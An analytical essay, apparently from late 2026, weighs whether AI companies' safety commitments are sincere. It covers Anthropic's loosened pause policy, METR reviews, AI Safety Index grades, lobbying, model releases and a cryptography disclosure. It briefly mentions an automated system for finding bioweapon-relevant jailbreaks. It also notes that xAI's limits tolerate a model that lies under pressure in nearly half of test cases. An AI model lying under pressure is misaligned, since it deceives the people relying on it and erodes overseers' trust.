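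Anthropic also took on new duties to publish regular risk reports, seek outside reviews of them and set public safety goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one goal on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find jailbreaks that could help someone make biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal.

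### A threshold that no longer means a pause

The policy's threshold for automated research shows what the February change means in practice. Anthropic crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI automation plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. If better algorithms and more computing power normally equaled a 9-fold increase in computing power each year, the doubled rate would equal an 81-fold increase.

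In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had also changed the threshold since its previous report. The timing of that change invites suspicion, though it may have been a reasonable clarification.

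METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, just before Anthropic's stock market listing, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its safety framework, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

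Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause if its models' capabilities exceeded its safeguards. Under the current policy, if its models cross the research threshold, the company must pursue ambitious security research, keep complete logs of its critical development work, systematically test its models' alignment and publish the results, but it may continue training. Anthropic therefore went beyond its policy's requirements when it delayed its next model.

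### The other developers' frameworks

OpenAI loosened its promise earlier, in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to allow itself weaker safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk under the framework.

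Google DeepMind broadened its framework in September 2025 to cover harmful manipulation and more of the risks from misaligned models, including models it uses internally. In February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" level of risk. Its framework has since become more detailed and now covers loss of control. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. The reviewers also could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

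Microsoft's 2025 framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. That is close to the promise Anthropic dropped, and Suleyman has since made a similar pledge about superintelligence. But Microsoft has less to lose by keeping its word, because it can sell Anthropic's models and use OpenAI's technology while its own models are paused.

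xAI set numerical limits in August 2025, but one of them was very loose. It would accept a model that lied in just under half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. The index's reviewers found no procedure that linked a breach of xAI's limits to a decision about release.

If every company promises to stop only when its rivals do, none has to stop first. The Future of Life Institute points out that the companies' calls for a coordinated pause also leave open what would trigger one, what would end it and who would decide. Until someone settles those questions, a company can support a pause in principle without expecting to carry one out.

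### What the AI Safety Index measures

The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best. The overall score is the average across areas on the American scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
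|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Every company scored higher for sharing information than for existential safety, which covers the company's strategy and research for keeping very powerful AI under control. This is consistent with companies doing the easier things first, since publishing a model's instructions is much easier than showing that people could control an AI more capable than themselves.

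In July 2026, the index's reviewers were still asking Mistral and Zhipu for the safety frameworks the two companies had promised in Seoul. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time since the index began, did not return the institute's survey.

The report's reviewers wanted OpenAI to assess the risks of internal models before using them widely. That advice looks better in hindsight. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the report on 7 July, and two weeks later OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an internal model.

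The grades are less objective than their decimal points make them look. Reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute could not verify what companies told it, so a company that writes good documents may score better than one that is equally careful but says less. On two indicators, companies gain credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. Microsoft and Moonshot received no grade. The evidence predates the summer break-ins and the September promises. The wide gap between Anthropic and xAI probably reflects a real difference, but the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not.

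Anthropic's record on military work is mixed. Future of Life Institute reviewers noted that the company, like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had dropped an earlier ban on military uses. Anthropic then lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Those are two of the dangers Amodei stresses most, so the refusal is strong evidence that he means what he says about them. But when reporters asked about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a person had made the final decision. If Anthropic cannot find out how customers use its model, it will struggle to enforce any limits on that use.

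### Lobbying and elections

Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Anthropic and OpenAI each reported roughly $3 million. Anthropic's total had been about $700,000 a year earlier. Google and Microsoft also spend several times as much as Anthropic. These totals cover lobbying on all issues, including privacy and tax, so they are weak evidence of how hard the larger companies lobby on AI safety.

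Election spending is easier to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules, according to *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026). The group opposes super PACs funded by investors in OpenAI, the largest of which is Leading the Future. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.) Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

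Leading the Future, which OpenAI president Brockman helped fund, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which OpenAI supports. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to Trump's main super PAC in 2025. These were personal donations, and OpenAI is not responsible for how its president spends his own money. Still, a legislator deciding whether to propose another safety law would probably pay more attention to the campaign against Bores than to OpenAI's endorsement.

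By February 2026, Meta had committed $65 million to helping candidates friendly to the AI industry in state elections, the New York Times reported. This fits Zuckerberg's view that new safety laws are mostly unnecessary. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, mainly to elect Trump, so his donations are weak evidence of his views on AI.

Anthropic's $20 million donation matches its stated policy, but it was only about 0.005 percent of the company's value, which investors put at $380 billion that month. The donation also supported rules that some of Anthropic's rivals opposed, so a company seeking a commercial advantage might have made the same donation. The timing was awkward too, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two weeks later.

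### Releases after the September statements

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Another of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, had briefly ranked first in the world, though only selected users could try it. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October and a much cheaper model, Muse Ember, within a month. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 by late November.

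According to International Business Times UK, Musk said on 10 November that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Nothing in the prediction suggests restraint, though someone who wanted the field to slow down could still want to catch up first.

Counting releases is a rough test of pacing, which concerns how fast companies develop more capable models. A cheap model like Ember does not advance the frontier, and companies had trained some of the released models before September. The training delays at Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence because they affect future models.

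*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic was pausing general releases. This pause is harder to judge because the company already had one of the two highest-ranked models on sale, so it gave up less by waiting than a company in fifth place would have. The pause will be stronger evidence that Anthropic's conduct matches its position if the company maintains it after a rival takes the lead.

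### Whether the evaluators have started

Anthropic's embedded evaluators have started work. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

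METR's first results show both the value of this access and its limits. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason if the company is worried about a race, but it would also be convenient if the company were trying to win one. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe which findings relied on the redacted evidence.

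*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) shares Karpf's doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account, and adds that METR has too few staff. METR acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The November reviews partly answer these concerns, because METR publicly questioned, just before Anthropic sold shares, whether the company's models had crossed a threshold, but the reviews don't address METR's lack of authority.

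Anthropic's partnership with Accenture raises a more ordinary conflict of interest. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture has also had a business group dedicated to helping clients adopt Claude since late 2025. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, and a firm that earns money when its clients use Claude does not fit that rule well.

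Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" in September and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That promise is more demanding than the White House accord, which a company could satisfy with a conventional audit.

### OpenAI's postponed listing and Robinson's resignation

Altman announced in an interview on 11 September that he would not take OpenAI public in 2026, Berkowitz reported. Amodei's essay appeared the next day, so the decision was not a response to it. Altman argued that OpenAI could do its safety work better as a private company. This is plausible, because public shareholders can sell when growth slows, and managers who fear a falling share price may hesitate to hold back a product.

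Postponing a listing does not slow the development of any model, though. OpenAI had been able to raise money privately, and a private company reveals less about its finances. The decision would be stronger evidence of restraint if OpenAI had given up money it could not get elsewhere. Anthropic listed its shares in November, so its managers now face the pressure that Altman said he wanted to avoid. Amodei had already said in February that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

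By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Its training delays support the claim that it slows down. But OpenAI did not address his criticism of its culture, and Robinson had seen how the company turned test results into public claims, a process outsiders cannot observe.

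Resignations don't clearly favour either company. Besides Jacob Coxon, Anthropic lost the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, who wrote in February that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". People who resign are not a fair sample of staff. Still, Sharma and Robinson both said the problem was how their employer worked day to day, which outsiders cannot learn from a published framework.

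### The cryptography statement of 5 December

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, working independently on tests of unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because the problem is mathematical, an ordinary software update cannot fix it. Users have to move to different methods, such as the US government's post-quantum standards, which the discoveries do not affect.

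The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Both brought forward their own switch to the newer standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

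The two companies showed restraint, since either could have published a famous result whose importance mathematicians would have recognised immediately. They were also following a professional norm, because security researchers normally give defenders time before publishing a flaw. Acting together may have made this easier, as neither company lost the credit to the other.

Secrecy makes it harder for everyone else to judge the risk. For example, the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the mathematics that Bitcoin's signatures depend on. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) warns that two companies and the officials they consult are becoming the private holders of this knowledge. On 2 December, the NSA had called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information,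 while a joint notice from three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Outsiders could not tell which description was closer to the truth.

The NSA had asked for a pause in the research, according to New York Times reporting cited by Digg, but the companies announced none. In their statement, they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. That is a good argument here, especially since two companies found weaknesses independently and a third could do the same. But Sacks and Huang make the same argument against slowing AI in general. Amodei and Altman could answer that looking for flaws is a form of safety testing, whereas training a more capable model creates new dangers. The distinction is reasonable but not clear-cut, because it took more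 capable models to find these flaws.

### Self-interest or sincere concern

A cynical reading is that the companies warn about AI because warnings advertise their products and lead to rules that burden their rivals. A more sympathetic reading is that their leaders are frightened of AI but cannot stop developing it while their competitors continue. Dramatic essays, support for regulation and promises that depend on what competitors do are consistent with both readings, so most of what the companies say is weak evidence for either one.

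Acts that require sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than statements, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. If a sincere company would endorse Amodei's essay 90 percent of the time and a cynical one 80 percent, an endorsement raises the chance of sincerity only from 50 to 53 percent. If a sincere company would delay its training 60 percent of the time and a cynical one 20 percent, a delay raises the chance to 75 percent. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate that an act is stronger evidence of sincerity when a cynical company is much less likely to do it than a sincere one.

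Anthropic's lost Pentagon contract and training delay are the strongest evidence of sincerity, and its public correction about the severity of its models' break-ins is further evidence. The strongest evidence against Anthropic's sincerity is that it dropped its pause promise before any rival had forced it to. The evidence for OpenAI's sincerity is weaker because its delays followed serious security failures that would have worried a purely commercial company too. Google DeepMind's releases are more consistent with insincerity, but they may just reflect the priorities of managers who never endorsed a slowdown.

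Amodei argues in his November essay that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards more effectively when it leads, though he concedes that leading also speeds up the field. On that theory, releasing a better model counts as safety work, which makes his case harder to test. A sincere Anthropic would behave like a greedy one much of the time, and the two would differ only when safety required the company to fall behind.

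Future evidence could distinguish between the two readings. The antitrust suit over the September statements might reveal internal messages in which executives discuss safety and market share without expecting the public to read them. Lawmakers could also propose rules that would burden the leading company most, such as a long waiting period for any model that advances the frontier, and see which companies still lobby for them. OpenAI could give its evaluators the right to publish criticism without its approval.

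Anthropic faces two tests in January 2027. It plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It must also decide whether its safety work has progressed enough to begin training its next model. If it extends the delay while Google and xAI catch up, the cynical reading will be much harder to defend. Starting on time would be weaker evidence, because the safety work might be ready, and the public would need METR's assessment to know whether it was.
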